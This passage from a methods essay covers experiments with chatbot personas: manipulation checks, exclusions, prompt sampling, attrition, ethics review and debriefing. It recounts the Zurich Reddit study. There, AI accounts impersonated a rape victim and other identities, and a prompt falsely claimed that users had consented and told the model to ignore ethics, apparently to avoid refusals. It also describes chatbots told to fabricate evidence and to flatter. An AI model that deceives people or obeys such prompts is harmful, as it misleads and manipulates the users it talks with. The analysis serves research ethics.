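Asking participants about the persona before measuring the outcome can change the outcome. If researchers ask "How much did the adviser take your side?" straight after the chat, some people will only then realise that it took their side in everything, and they may discount its advice before they rate how right they were. In *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) argue that such a check can undo an effect, strengthen it or even create it. They describe a study in which sorrow lowered people's satisfaction with life, but not if the researchers had first asked how they felt. In another line of research, the ease of recalling something influenced people's judgements only when they had first rated how easy it was.

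Asking afterwards avoids this but makes the answer harder to interpret. Someone who has just said they were in the right has a reason to remember the adviser as fair. Hauser and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a participant punishes an opponent and then infers from their own action that they must have been angry.

*The Key Role of Manipulation Checks for Validity Control* defends the checks as a critical test of the premises behind a hypothesis. Hauser and colleagues also want to keep checks, but prefer to run them in a pilot shortly before the study, with people like the eventual participants. Kirk and colleagues did this by having separate participants rate each dose of relationship-seeking before the main trials.

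Chatbot researchers can check the persona without interrupting participants by coding the transcripts, an advantage most psychologists don't have. They can make this the main check, measure how people perceive the persona in a pilot, and ask any remaining questions after measuring the outcomes. Open questions reveal less about what is being studied than rating scales do, but they still make participants stop and assess the AI, which could affect their later answers. Cheng and colleagues, for example, had all participants write their impression of the AI before rating their own conduct.

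If the question about how participants perceived the persona has to come before the outcome measures, researchers can ask it of a random half of each arm and check whether the persona's effect differs between those who were asked and those who weren't. Detecting a difference as large as the effect itself takes about four times as many participants as detecting the effect.

### Why nobody should be dropped for failing

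Researchers may want to exclude people who say that the agreeing adviser did not take their side. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had dropped people after a check like this. Dropping people this way is a problem because the arm participants are assigned to influences who passes the check.

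Dropping participants who fail the check can create a false effect, even when the failure rate is the same in both arms. Suppose each arm has 400 people and the adviser has no effect. Half of each arm are confident people who rate their certainty at 5, and half are doubtful people who rate it at 4, so both means are 4.5. In the agreeing arm, 80 confident people fail the check because the agreement struck them as simple fairness. In the neutral arm, 80 doubtful people fail because they took a neutral reply as approval. The failure rate is 20% in both arms. After these people are dropped, the agreeing arm has 120 confident and 200 doubtful people, with a mean of 4.375, and the neutral arm has 200 confident and 120 doubtful people, with a mean of 4.625. The difference of −0.25 comes entirely from the exclusions.

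Excluding participants who fail a check can therefore bias results even when failure rates are equal across arms. In a 2,733-person replication of a survey experiment on support for a nuclear strike, Aronow and colleagues found similar failure rates in two of the arms (6.4% and 7.5%), but different kinds of people failed in each. Excluding those who failed made the original study's main finding look weaker than it was.

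They also work out how much uncertainty dropping people creates. The natural target is the average effect among people who would pass in either arm, but nobody can tell which of the people who passed these are. With two arms, the worst case comes from trimming a share of each arm's remaining ratings, from the top or the bottom, equal to

failure rate in the other arm / pass rate in this arm.

If 10% fail in each arm, the share is 0.10/0.90, or 11%. For ratings that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, trimming 11% from one end moves an arm's mean by about 0.32 points. A difference of 0.50 between the arms among those who passed is then compatible with a true effect from −0.14 to 1.14.

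If an attention check comes before the conversation, researchers can safely exclude people who fail it, because the persona can't have influenced their answers. The results then apply to attentive people.

### Correcting for uneven delivery

Keeping everyone dilutes the measured effect, and more so if the trait also turns up in control chats. Suppose that coders find the trait in 90% of treated chats and 30% of control chats, and that the raw difference in the outcome is 0.24 points. A common correction divides this by the difference in delivery:

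0.24 / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.40.

If assignment to the persona never removes the trait, 30% of people would meet the trait in either arm, 10% would meet it in neither, and 60% would meet it only in the treated arm. If assignment also affects the outcome only by determining whether the trait appears, the first two groups contribute nothing to the raw difference of 0.24. The whole difference then comes from the remaining 60%, whose average effect is 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40. This effect may not hold for the other 40%.

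Statisticians call the second supposition the exclusion restriction. Aronow and colleagues doubt that it will usually hold when researchers use a manipulation check in this way, and there are particular reasons to doubt it with chatbot personas. The same person might get one approving remark from the control chatbot but approval in every reply from the agreeing adviser, yet both chats would count as having the trait. The prompt also changes other behavior. The sycophantic chatbot that Cheng and colleagues built considered the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the disapproving one. If changes like these moved everyone in the treated arm by 0.10 points, the trait's presence would account for only 0.14, and the corrected effect would be 0.14/0.60, or 0.23.

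The assumption that assigning participants to a persona never stops them from encountering its trait is also doubtful. A suspicious participant might tell the agreeing adviser to be honest and get criticism, when the neutral adviser would have given the same participant some praise.

The judge's mistakes also affect the result. If it misses the trait in 10% of the chats that have it and wrongly finds it in 10% of those that don't, the measured gap is 0.8 times the real one. A measured gap of 0.60 then corresponds to a real gap of 0.75, and the corrected effect is 0.24/0.75, or 0.32. Scoring how strongly each chat shows the trait, rather than whether it appears, would account for differences in strength but not for side effects of the prompt.

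Other researchers put participants' ratings of the persona into a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the effect passes through the perceived trait. Han and Lee (2024) simulated this in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* and got unstable estimates when the manipulation worked well and the ratings contained little error. The ratings then almost duplicate the assigned arm, so the analysis can hardly separate their effects. Even a stable estimate would be only correlational.

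The raw 0.24 is the result that random assignment supports, so researchers should report it first, with the 90% and 30% beside it. They can then give the 0.40 as a secondary estimate, provided they state its assumptions and show how much it changes when those assumptions fail.

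## Can one prompt and one model stand for a trait?

A study might have 500 people talk to a warm adviser and 500 to a neutral one, and every check might confirm that the warm adviser came across as warm. The study still contains only one warm prompt, running on one model. Another team might write a prompt that readers find just as warm but that produces more reassurance or fewer questions, and people might respond to it differently. Researchers can learn a lot from the thousand participants about how people vary, but nothing about how warm prompts vary.

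### From words to prompts

Psychologists who study language had the same problem with words. An experimenter might time people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs, then test the difference in reading times against the variation among readers alone. *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Clark, 1973) criticised this practice because it treats the 40 words as "fixed", meaning the only words of interest, so the test can't support a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) add that nobody could list every possible sentence, so language materials usually have to be a sample. Nobody could list every way to write a warm prompt either, so the prompts in an experiment usually have to be a sample too.

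Ignoring this can produce many false positives. Simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) showed that the error rate can exceed the intended one. They also showed that researchers can limit the problem by first testing how much the items and people's responses to the treatment vary, then choosing the main test accordingly. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, replied that researchers often misread Clark and that some designs need no separate analysis of the items. For example, if every word appears equally often in both conditions, differences between words largely cancel out. But a prompt that makes a chatbot warm can't also serve in the neutral arm, so persona studies can rarely use this design.

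*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives a clinical example that is closer to a persona study. Some therapists give patients a new treatment for depression and others give the standard one. If the analysis doesn't account for which therapist treated each patient, a few gifted therapists in the first group can make the new treatment look better than it is. In a persona study, the prompts correspond to the therapists.

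### How much does a single prompt cost?

Let σ be the standard deviation of people's ratings within an arm, and σp the standard deviation of the average ratings that different prompts for the same trait would produce. With k prompts and n people in each arm, the variance of the difference between two arms is

2(σp²/k + σ²/n).

The error variance of each arm's mean has two parts, one from its sample of prompts and one from its sample of people. The difference between two arms has twice that variance. This simplifies the formula that Judd and colleagues give for such designs.

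Take σ = 1 and an invented σp of 0.15. In the study of quarrels, where ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that means prompts for the same trait typically differ from their average by about 0.2 points. With 500 people per arm, the standard error is

√[2(0.0225/1 + 1/500)] ≈ 0.22

with one prompt per arm and 0.09 with ten. A researcher who leaves out the prompts would report 0.06. If warmth had no effect on average, that researcher would still find a significant difference about 58% of the time with one prompt per arm, and 18% of the time with ten.

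| Prompts per arm | Standard error with 500 people per arm | Standard error with 5,000 people per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

In the first row, recruiting ten times as many people makes almost no difference. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) shows that a study's chance of detecting an effect can level off well below 100%, however many people it recruits. Conventional sample-size calculations miss this limit because they treat the materials as fixed.

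A study with one prompt per arm also can't estimate σp, because its two prompts differ in trait as well as wording. It can honestly report the smaller standard error if it limits its claim to those two prompts. That claim is enough for a company deciding whether to adopt a particular prompt, but a paper whose title says that warmth affects people is making the broader claim.

### Several prompts, models and topics

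The most direct remedy is to write several prompts for each arm and randomly assign each participant to one of them. It is easy to have a language model paraphrase one prompt ten times, but the paraphrases will all reflect the first author's idea of warmth, so they will probably differ less than prompts from ten independent authors. It would be better to have several people write prompts from the same definition of the trait and to keep every prompt that passes a check set in advance.

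Researchers could reduce σp by discarding prompts that behave unusually in the pilot. But Judd and colleagues point out that making materials more alike limits the results to materials of that kind.

The analysis has to allow for the prompts as well. Researchers can average the ratings for each prompt and compare ten warm averages with ten neutral ones, which works well when the groups are equal in size. A mixed model is more flexible. It includes a "random effect" for each prompt, meaning that it treats the prompts as a sample and estimates how much they vary. In the statistical language R, a model for a study with several prompts and several language models could be

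`rating ~ arm + (1 | prompt) + (arm | model)`.

The last term lets the persona's effect differ from one language model to another. Because every model can run both the warm and the neutral prompts, a model that people like better raises the ratings in both arms, and the increase cancels out when the arms are compared. Variation in the effect itself does not cancel. If the effect has a standard deviation of τ across models, this variation adds roughly τ²/m to the variance of the estimate when m models are used. With τ = 0.10 and ten prompts per arm, the standard error would be 0.12 with two models and 0.10 with five.

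This variation can change a study's conclusion. Conlon and Schwardmann used two models and 30 tasks, and found that their more sycophantic prompt had different effects on the two models (p = 0.015). People's choices still converged when they talked to GPT-4o, but not when they talked to GPT-5.2. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models, and four commercial ones in the same experiment moved opinion by 8.6 to 11.8 points.

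Two models are too few to estimate τ, so researchers should report the result for each separately. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) warns against standard corrections for clustered data when there are few clusters, and suggests bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses. Models from the same company may also behave alike, so five of them may provide less evidence than five unrelated ones.

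Topics need sampling too, although some designs do this automatically. When participants describe their own quarrels, each brings a different one, so σ already includes the variation among quarrels. The first vignette study by Cheng and colleagues had 804 participants but only four disputes, so its result could depend on those disputes, much as the result of a one-prompt study could depend on its prompt.

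### More prompts or more people?

Every added prompt needs a pilot, tests on fixed messages and a check of its transcripts. Suppose this work costs $100 per prompt and each participant costs $4. An arm with one prompt and 500 participants then costs $2,100. The same money would cover nine prompts and 300 participants, which would reduce the standard error from 0.22 to 0.11.

The best number of people per prompt is

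n/k = (σ/σp) × √(cost of a prompt / cost of a person),

or about 33 here. If each prompt cost $500 to check, the best ratio would be about 75. With $2,500 per arm, three prompts and 250 people would give a standard error of 0.15, still well below the 0.22 from one prompt and 500 people.

These figures depend on σp, which researchers have to estimate from a pilot or an earlier study. The raw spread of the prompts' averages overestimates σp, because each average also contains chance differences among people. With 50 people per prompt, σp = 0.15 would produce a spread of √(0.15² + 1/50), or about 0.21. A mixed model corrects for this automatically, though the estimate will be rough with only a few prompts.

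### Planning for small effects

Wharton's *Guidelines for Stat Power Sample Size* (2021) tell researchers to choose the smallest effect they want to detect, and the statistical test, before collecting data. The rule of 16/d² people per arm gives 400 for d = 0.20, about the size of the effects that Ibrahim and colleagues found in their three-week experiment. Allowing for prompts, and with σ = 1, the rule becomes

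1/n = d²/16 − σp²/k.

With σp still at 0.15, a study needs about 730 people per arm with 20 prompts per arm, and 4,000 with 10. With 9 prompts, the right-hand side is zero, so no number of people would be enough. The true numbers are slightly higher because researchers must also estimate σp from the data.

Measuring the outcome before the conversation and adjusting for it reduces the other part of the error but leaves σp unchanged. If the earlier and later ratings correlate at 0.7, the adjustment removes about half of σ², which reduces that part of the error as much as doubling the number of people would.

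### When can the same person meet both personas?

In a within-person design, each participant talks to both advisers, so stable differences between people cancel out. If a person's two ratings correlate at ρ, a design that gives each person only one adviser needs 2/(1 − ρ) times as many people for the same precision. That is four times as many at ρ = 0.5 and eight times at ρ = 0.75. *Statistical Power of Within and Between-Subjects Designs in Economic Experiments* (2014) reports the same range, four to eight times, from simulations based on field experiments about gifts and effort. But the within-person design reduces only the error from people. With one warm prompt and one neutral prompt, the standard error still could not fall below 0.21.

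The first conversation can affect responses to the second, a problem called carry-over. Suppose that warmth raises certainty by 0.30 points, and that people who meet the warm adviser first remain 0.10 points surer when they talk to the neutral one. If half of the participants have that order, the neutral average rises by 0.05 and the measured effect falls to 0.25. Carry-over can also inflate the effect. A neutral adviser may seem cold after a warm one, and if that lowered certainty by 0.10 points, the measured effect would be 0.35. Randomising the order doesn't remove either error, but it lets researchers compare the advisers using only people's first conversations, which carry-over can't affect.

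Within-person designs work best for short, separate decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann gave each person ten different tasks in random order and detected no difference in effects across the ten positions (p = 0.91). Looking only at each person's first task gives a comparison between people, with about 500 in each condition. Within-person designs are less suited to studying advice about a quarrel, since someone an adviser has just persuaded can't return to being undecided. They would suit studies of attachment even less, because people who have spent a month growing fond of one chatbot bring that experience to the next.

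### When the unpleasant persona loses more people

Participants can quit if an adviser annoys them. If confident people are the most likely to leave a critical adviser, the experiment's arms are no longer comparable. The same problem arises when researchers drop people who fail a manipulation check.

Suppose 95% of people finish with an agreeing adviser and 80% with a critical one, and the agreeing group ends up 0.20 standard deviations more certain. If everyone who would finish with the critical adviser would also finish with the agreeing one, then about 16% of the agreeing group's finishers (0.15/0.95) would have dropped out with the critical adviser. Trimming that share from the top or bottom of the group's ratings, as for failed manipulation checks, moves its mean by about 0.29 standard deviations if the ratings follow a bell curve. The effect among people who would finish with either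 adviser could therefore be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.49, before allowing for sampling error.

A mixed model doesn't solve this. It can run with missing data, but its estimates are unbiased only if the data are missing at random, which Judd and colleagues call "a highly dubious assumption". Preventing the loss is better. Researchers can assign the persona at the last moment, so that people who dislike surveys leave before assignment. They can also let participants end the chat early and still pay them to answer the final questions, so that those who leave the chat early stay in the analysis, in the arm they were randomly assigned to.

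### What to fix in advance

Using many prompts gives researchers more ways to fool themselves. With ten prompts, 50 people on each and σp = 0.15, the warm prompt with the best result will on average appear 0.32 standard deviations above the mean of the ten, although its expected true advantage is only 0.17. Preregistration (publishing the plan before collecting data) prevents the team from presenting that prompt as the one they meant to test. Lin lists what studies of language models should specify and report. Most of the list applies here, and the table adapts it to the study of quarrels.

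| Item | What to preregister |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The full text of every warm and neutral prompt |
| Model | Exact version, sampling settings, dates of use, and a plan in case the provider changes it |
| Main comparison | Average certainty with all warm prompts against all neutral ones, with a random effect for prompt |
| Sample size | Smallest effect of interest 0.20; 20 prompts and 750 people per arm; no early stopping |
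| Exclusions | Only people who fail an attention check before assignment |
| Missing data | Dropout by arm and by prompt; trimmed estimates if the arms differ |

Conlon and Schwardmann screened out 13.6% of people for wrong answers before any task began, so this screening can't bias the comparison. They also preregistered that they would exclude anyone who never wrote more than the opening message. That rule is riskier because the chatbot's behaviour could affect who is excluded, but it removed only one person.

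### After the model is gone

A hosted model may disappear before anyone tries to repeat the study. If the researchers have published their prompts, settings, code, ratings and anonymised transcripts, others can still check the statistics and recode the conversations. But they can't produce new conversations with the same model, which is another reason to use an open model and archive its weights. Lin notes that even while a hosted model is available, its replies can vary between requests at a temperature of zero.

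The model used as a judge can also become unavailable. Conlon and Schwardmann used Claude Sonnet 4 to rate chatbots' replies, but its developer retired it from the API before they had finished comparing models, so they rated the later additions with Sonnet 4.5. Researchers can have the new judge re-rate some of the stored replies to check whether the two judges apply the same standard.

A replication on a newer model tests something different from an exact repeat. In *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015) argue that replicators should draw new materials anyway, and often more of them, to make sure that the result didn't depend on the original ones. If the effect appears again with new prompts and a new model, there is much stronger evidence that the trait caused it. If it doesn't, the original result may have been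 a false positive, or the old model may have expressed the trait differently. Archived replies to a standard set of messages would help replicators distinguish these explanations by letting them check, for example, whether the new chatbot is as warm as the old one.

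## What do ethics review and consent require?

With larger samples and more prompts, more people talk to a chatbot built to influence them. Before recruiting anyone, university researchers normally submit their plan to an ethics committee, which US universities call an institutional review board. The committee weighs the risk to participants against the value of the study and asks whether people can meaningfully agree to take part.

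Personas complicate both consent and the assessment of risk. Participants who know that their AI adviser will agree with whatever they say will discount its agreement, so researchers usually can't explain the manipulation until after the experiment. The risk also varies between participants. Flattery may do little harm to someone who is annoyed with a flatmate but a lot to someone who is losing touch with reality, and researchers can rarely tell the two apart from a recruitment form.

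### Approving text that nobody has written yet

An ethics committee can review a live chatbot's prompt, but it can't read every word participants will see, as it can with a questionnaire. The same prompt can produce very different treatments depending on the model. In their fourth study, Costello and colleagues gave four models the same instructions to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Fact-checking software rated 88.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's supporting claims false, compared with 82.1% for Grok 4, 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.6% for GPT-5.2. A committee that had seen only GPT-5.2's conversations would have thought it was approving a chatbot that rarely made false claims. A model can also change during a study, as Gemini 3 Pro did in this one when Google upgraded it to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

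Reviewers therefore need to approve a particular model along with the prompt, and to see sample conversations, including some with simulated users in distress. They will still miss rare failures. If one conversation in 500 contained a reply that could hurt someone, a small pilot would probably miss the problem, but the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, with about 37,500 rated conversations, would have included about 75 such conversations. Researchers also need a way to notice and stop a bad conversation while it is happening.

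Privacy is a second problem, because people tell chatbots a lot of private information. Participants in the four-week trial rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average, and the relationship-seeking chatbots raised it by a further 2.5 points, so the persona can increase the amount of private information that the researchers have to protect. A participant who describes a quarrel also reveals things about the other person, who has not consented to the study.

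Researchers who host an open model may still send conversations to another company. Kirk and colleagues steered a Llama model but used GPT-4o to summarise earlier conversations for the chatbots with memory. A consent form should name the companies whose models will process what participants write.

### What the rules say about deception

In the United States, the federal Common Rule governs government-funded research with people, and many universities apply it more widely. It exempts some studies of adults from full review if the intervention is "benign", which means brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to cause significant lasting harm. Researchers must also have no reason to expect that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. Participants must agree in advance, and the study must meet conditions on privacy. If researchers deceive participants about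 the nature or purposes of the research, the exemption applies only if participants agreed beforehand to be kept unaware of them or misled about them.

A ten-minute chat about a quarrel could qualify. Four weeks with a chatbot that seeks a relationship would hardly count as brief.

A study that doesn't qualify can still withhold information if the committee agrees to alter the usual consent. The Common Rule allows this when the risk is minimal, the study couldn't practicably be done without the change, and the change doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Risk is minimal when it is no greater than the risks people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Where appropriate, researchers must also tell participants more afterwards.

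The American Psychological Association's ethics code is stricter about the reasons for deceiving people. Psychologists may do so only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible. They may not deceive people about research they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

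The right to withdraw data can bias the comparison between arms. People who learn that their chatbot flattered them may be more embarrassed, and so more likely to withdraw their data, than people who learn that theirs was neutral. Researchers have to accept this, but they can report how many people in each arm withdrew their data.

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that harmfully exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. But the Act doesn't apply to systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

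The research exemption probably covers a chatbot that exists only for a university experiment, but probably not a persona that a company tests on its customers. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a university chatbot made by adding a new prompt to a commercial model, because the model also has uses outside research. Even without the exemption, a short chat that leaves someone slightly surer of their position in a quarrel seems unlikely to meet the threshold of significant harm.

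Researchers also have a contract with the company whose model they use. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies barred customers from using its services to manipulate or deceive people. Approval from a university committee doesn't change these terms, so a team planning a deceptive persona should ask the provider first or use an open model.

### Consent that doesn't give the study away

Researchers can often withhold the hypothesis without lying. In the invented study of quarrels, the consent form might read:

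> You will talk with an AI chatbot about a real quarrel. We have given the chatbot instructions that we will not describe until the end of the study, and we may not tell you its full purpose before then. The chatbot's replies may be one-sided or wrong. Please do not rely on them when deciding what to do. You can stop at any time and will still be paid.

This tells participants that they will be missing information and leaves them free to refuse. It also makes them warier than ordinary users, which may weaken the effect. Calling the chatbot "an impartial adviser" or saying that a person wrote its replies would be an outright lie, and the more a study deceives participants, the stronger its justification must be.

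The debriefing has to be more specific than the consent form:

> We told your chatbot to say that you were right in your quarrel. It would have said so whatever you had done, so its answer is not evidence of who was right.

Participants who close the browser partway through the chat will miss the debriefing. They may include the people the chatbot upset most, so researchers should also send it through the recruitment platform.

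### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, without their consent. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The researchers replied to these posts from accounts that hid their use of AI. They left 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

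*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unsigned draft, describes three randomly assigned conditions. In the first, the models received only the post. In the second, another model first inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. In the third, the researchers used a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. In every condition, the software drafted 16 replies, a language model chose the best, and an account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

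Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators' statement in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). In the prompt for guessing personal details, the researchers told the model that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", though users had done neither. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt, which also included an instruction not to worry about ethics or privacy, presumably to keep the model from refusing.

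The draft says the university's ethics committee approved the study. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding. The researchers did not tell users about the experiment while it was running, and they later admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments.

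The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended the work, saying that it yielded important insights, that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment* quotes the opposing argument that publication would encourage more researchers to intrude on communities. After the public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

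The researchers defended the study by saying that disclosure would have made it unfeasible, that users of this forum ask for arguments against their views, and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also said that a team member had checked every comment for harm. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, they claimed that no comment advocated a harmful position.

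These users had not asked for invented testimony, although they had asked for a debate and a label on every comment would have changed the experiment. Readers give weight to a rape survivor's account because the writer lived through what it describes, and here nobody had. The human check also does little to justify the study, since comments with false identities passed it.

The researchers also had feasible alternatives to covert posting. They could have asked the moderators, one of whom told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to help researchers who approach it first. With the moderators' agreement, they could have announced that some comments over the next few months would come from AI. *Reddit Conversation Laboratory* describes consent-based experiments that researchers have run on Reddit with openly labelled chatbots.

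The results were weaker than the researchers suggested, which matters because a study's value is supposed to justify its deception. The AI comments earned deltas 18% of the time with personal details, 17% without them and 9% with the fine-tuned model, compared with 3% for human comments. But the researchers randomised posts only among the three AI conditions, so the comparison with humans, who chose where to comment, is not experimental. They dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts because users had later deleted them. Profiling people, the most intrusive part of the study, made almost no difference, though the researchers couldn't have known this beforehand.

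The critics disagree with the university mainly about what counts as a risk. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst argues that research participants provide a service, so researchers owe them information even about low risks. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. Losing that trust harms the whole forum, including people who never received a reply from the accounts, and a form that covers only the risk to each participant will omit this harm.

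### Safeguards in studies with consent

Stanford's review board approved the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, who reduced the risk mainly by limiting what people discussed. In the live study, participants recalled a conflict similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. The researchers chose relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress and sensitive disclosures. Afterwards, they told all participants whether their chatbot had been built to agree or disagree, and explained that its stance was not a real judgement of them.

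Leaving out serious conflicts protected participants but limited the findings, because flattery may matter most in those conflicts. The debriefing is especially important for people in the disapproving arm. They had described something from their own lives to a chatbot instructed to treat it as morally unacceptable, which few commercial products would do.

Participants in the trials by Kirk and colleagues needed more protection because they came back every weekday for a month. The UK AI Security Institute reviewed the trials through its research review process, and a departmental ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute also reviewed them. During every conversation, participants could press a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. They received educational material every week. At the end, an off-boarding session explained the purpose of the research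 and offered resources on relationships with AI.

Participants used the "Report Harm" button only to report technical problems, and 93.2% agreed that they had enjoyed the study. These results are reassuring about sudden distress but are weaker evidence about attachment, which grows slowly and can be pleasant. A person who is becoming too fond of a chatbot has no reason to press the button. The trial's measurements were better at detecting attachment, and showed that sadness at parting rose in the final week. Researchers could check such scores during a study and contact anyone whose scores rise sharply.

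In one of the weekly tasks, participants discussed with the chatbot whether they were willing to continue in the study. Consent includes the freedom to leave, and a chatbot designed to form a bond could make leaving harder. Bonuses for completing each week may have added to the pressure to stay. A committee could ask for a way to withdraw that doesn't involve the chatbot.

### Does a correction undo a false belief?

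Costello and colleagues measured whether their debriefing worked, whereas most researchers assume that theirs does. Their consent form had warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and MIT's committee had judged the research exempt from full review. After a chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants read that it might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a new GPT-4o chatbot, which had the whole transcript and the first chatbot's instructions and rebutted the first chatbot's false claims one by one. After this conversation, participants rated their belief again on the 100-point scale.

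| | Change after the misleading chat | Change after the correction | Final belief compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (GPT-4o without safeguards) | +13.6 | −19.2 | −5.8 |
| Study 2 (standard GPT-4o) | +11.9 | −15.4 | −3.2 |

The rows don't add up exactly because the first column adjusts for starting belief. One participant was 49% sure at the start that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, 99% sure after the misleading chat and 10% sure at the end.

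On average, then, people ended with less belief in the theory than they started with. They were still worse off than people randomly assigned to a chatbot that argued against the theory from the start. In study 1, that group's belief fell by 12.1 points, about twice as far. However, the correction addressed particular false claims, whereas the other chatbot argued against the theory as a whole.

The evidence also has gaps. Participants gave their last rating straight after the correction, so its effect may not have lasted. Everyone who heard the false case had to be corrected for ethical reasons, so there was no uncorrected group for comparison. Some people may have lowered their rating because they had just learned they had been fooled. A fall in the average rating also doesn't show that everyone recovered.

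The misleading chat also raised belief in conspiracy theories that had not been discussed. This effect may have survived the debriefing, since the final rating covered only the theory that had been discussed. Many of the chatbot's claims were true but misleading. In study 1, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims. Correcting only false statements would leave such arguments unanswered, so a debriefing should also explain why the conclusion is wrong.

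Flattery is harder to correct because it may contain no false statement. In 1975, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave people invented feedback on how well they could tell real suicide notes from fake ones. After learning that the feedback was invented, people still rated their own ability partly in line with it. Someone who has spent ten minutes hearing from a chatbot that they were right may likewise remain surer of it after learning why the chatbot said so. Cheng and colleagues took their ratings before the debriefing. Researchers could check for a lasting effect with one more question after the debriefing, asking participants again how right they were.

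### Should anyone test harmful personas on people?

One argument for testing these personas is that companies already sell similar chatbots. The sycophantic chatbot that Cheng and colleagues built was about as approving as leading commercial models, but its users were debriefed, unlike the public. Kirk and colleagues similarly argue that they studied a real risk with safeguards in place. Without such trials, companies will keep choosing how warm or flattering to make their products without knowing how this affects people.

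One objection is that researchers' duties to their participants don't shrink because a company behaves worse. This matters in practice because the Common Rule defines minimal risk partly by comparison with the risks of daily life. If committees use that baseline and everyday chatbots become more manipulative, the permitted risk rises with the harm that the research is supposed to prevent.

Random assignment also exposes people who would not have sought the exposure themselves. Only a third of participants in the four-week trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, but the researchers gave about 800 people a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month. They estimated one extra case for every 23 people, which implies that being assigned this chatbot caused about 35 participants to develop a pattern of wanting it more while liking it less. Those participants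 did not choose this effect, though it is mild and may fade.

The comparison with existing products also covers only some of the arms. Both warm chatbots in the four-week trial were more relationship-seeking than the typical 2025 product. Costello and colleagues explicitly allowed their chatbots to invent evidence, which ordinary products are not instructed to do. However, to avoid causing people to spread conspiracy theories, they had participants write mock social media posts instead of publishing real ones.

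Shorter and milder studies are safer, but they can miss the effects that matter most. Relationship-seeking chatbots changed people's interest in AI companionship and their beliefs about AI consciousness only after four weeks of use. If an ethics committee had approved only single-session studies, researchers would have missed both changes.

Researchers can avoid part of the dilemma by reducing exposure. They could recruit people who already ask a chatbot for personal advice, give half of them a less sycophantic version and leave the rest with the usual one. Nobody would receive more flattery than before, and a company could learn what it could gain by changing its product. This design can't show what a more extreme persona would do, and a consented trial with a tested correction is easier to defend than a covert one for studying that. Reducing a trait isn't always safer, though. In the four-week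 trial, the coldest chatbot most often left people feeling worse about it after they said goodbye.

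## Does a study chat resemble ordinary use?

The safeguards that ethics committees ask for also make a study chat less like an ordinary one. Someone who has quarrelled with a sister may open ChatGPT because they badly want to know whether they were right. A participant in the hypothetical study of quarrels opens a survey because it pays a few dollars, reads a warning that the chatbot may be one-sided, and recalls a quarrel when asked.

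Ecological validity is how closely a study resembles the situation researchers want to learn about. A randomized experiment with low ecological validity can still correctly measure how a persona affected the participants in that study, but the effect might be larger, smaller or absent elsewhere.

### Four settings

| Setting | What researchers gain | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a fixed reply | Everyone in an arm reads the same words, and large samples are cheap | Readers can't object or ask anything, and the problem is often someone else's |
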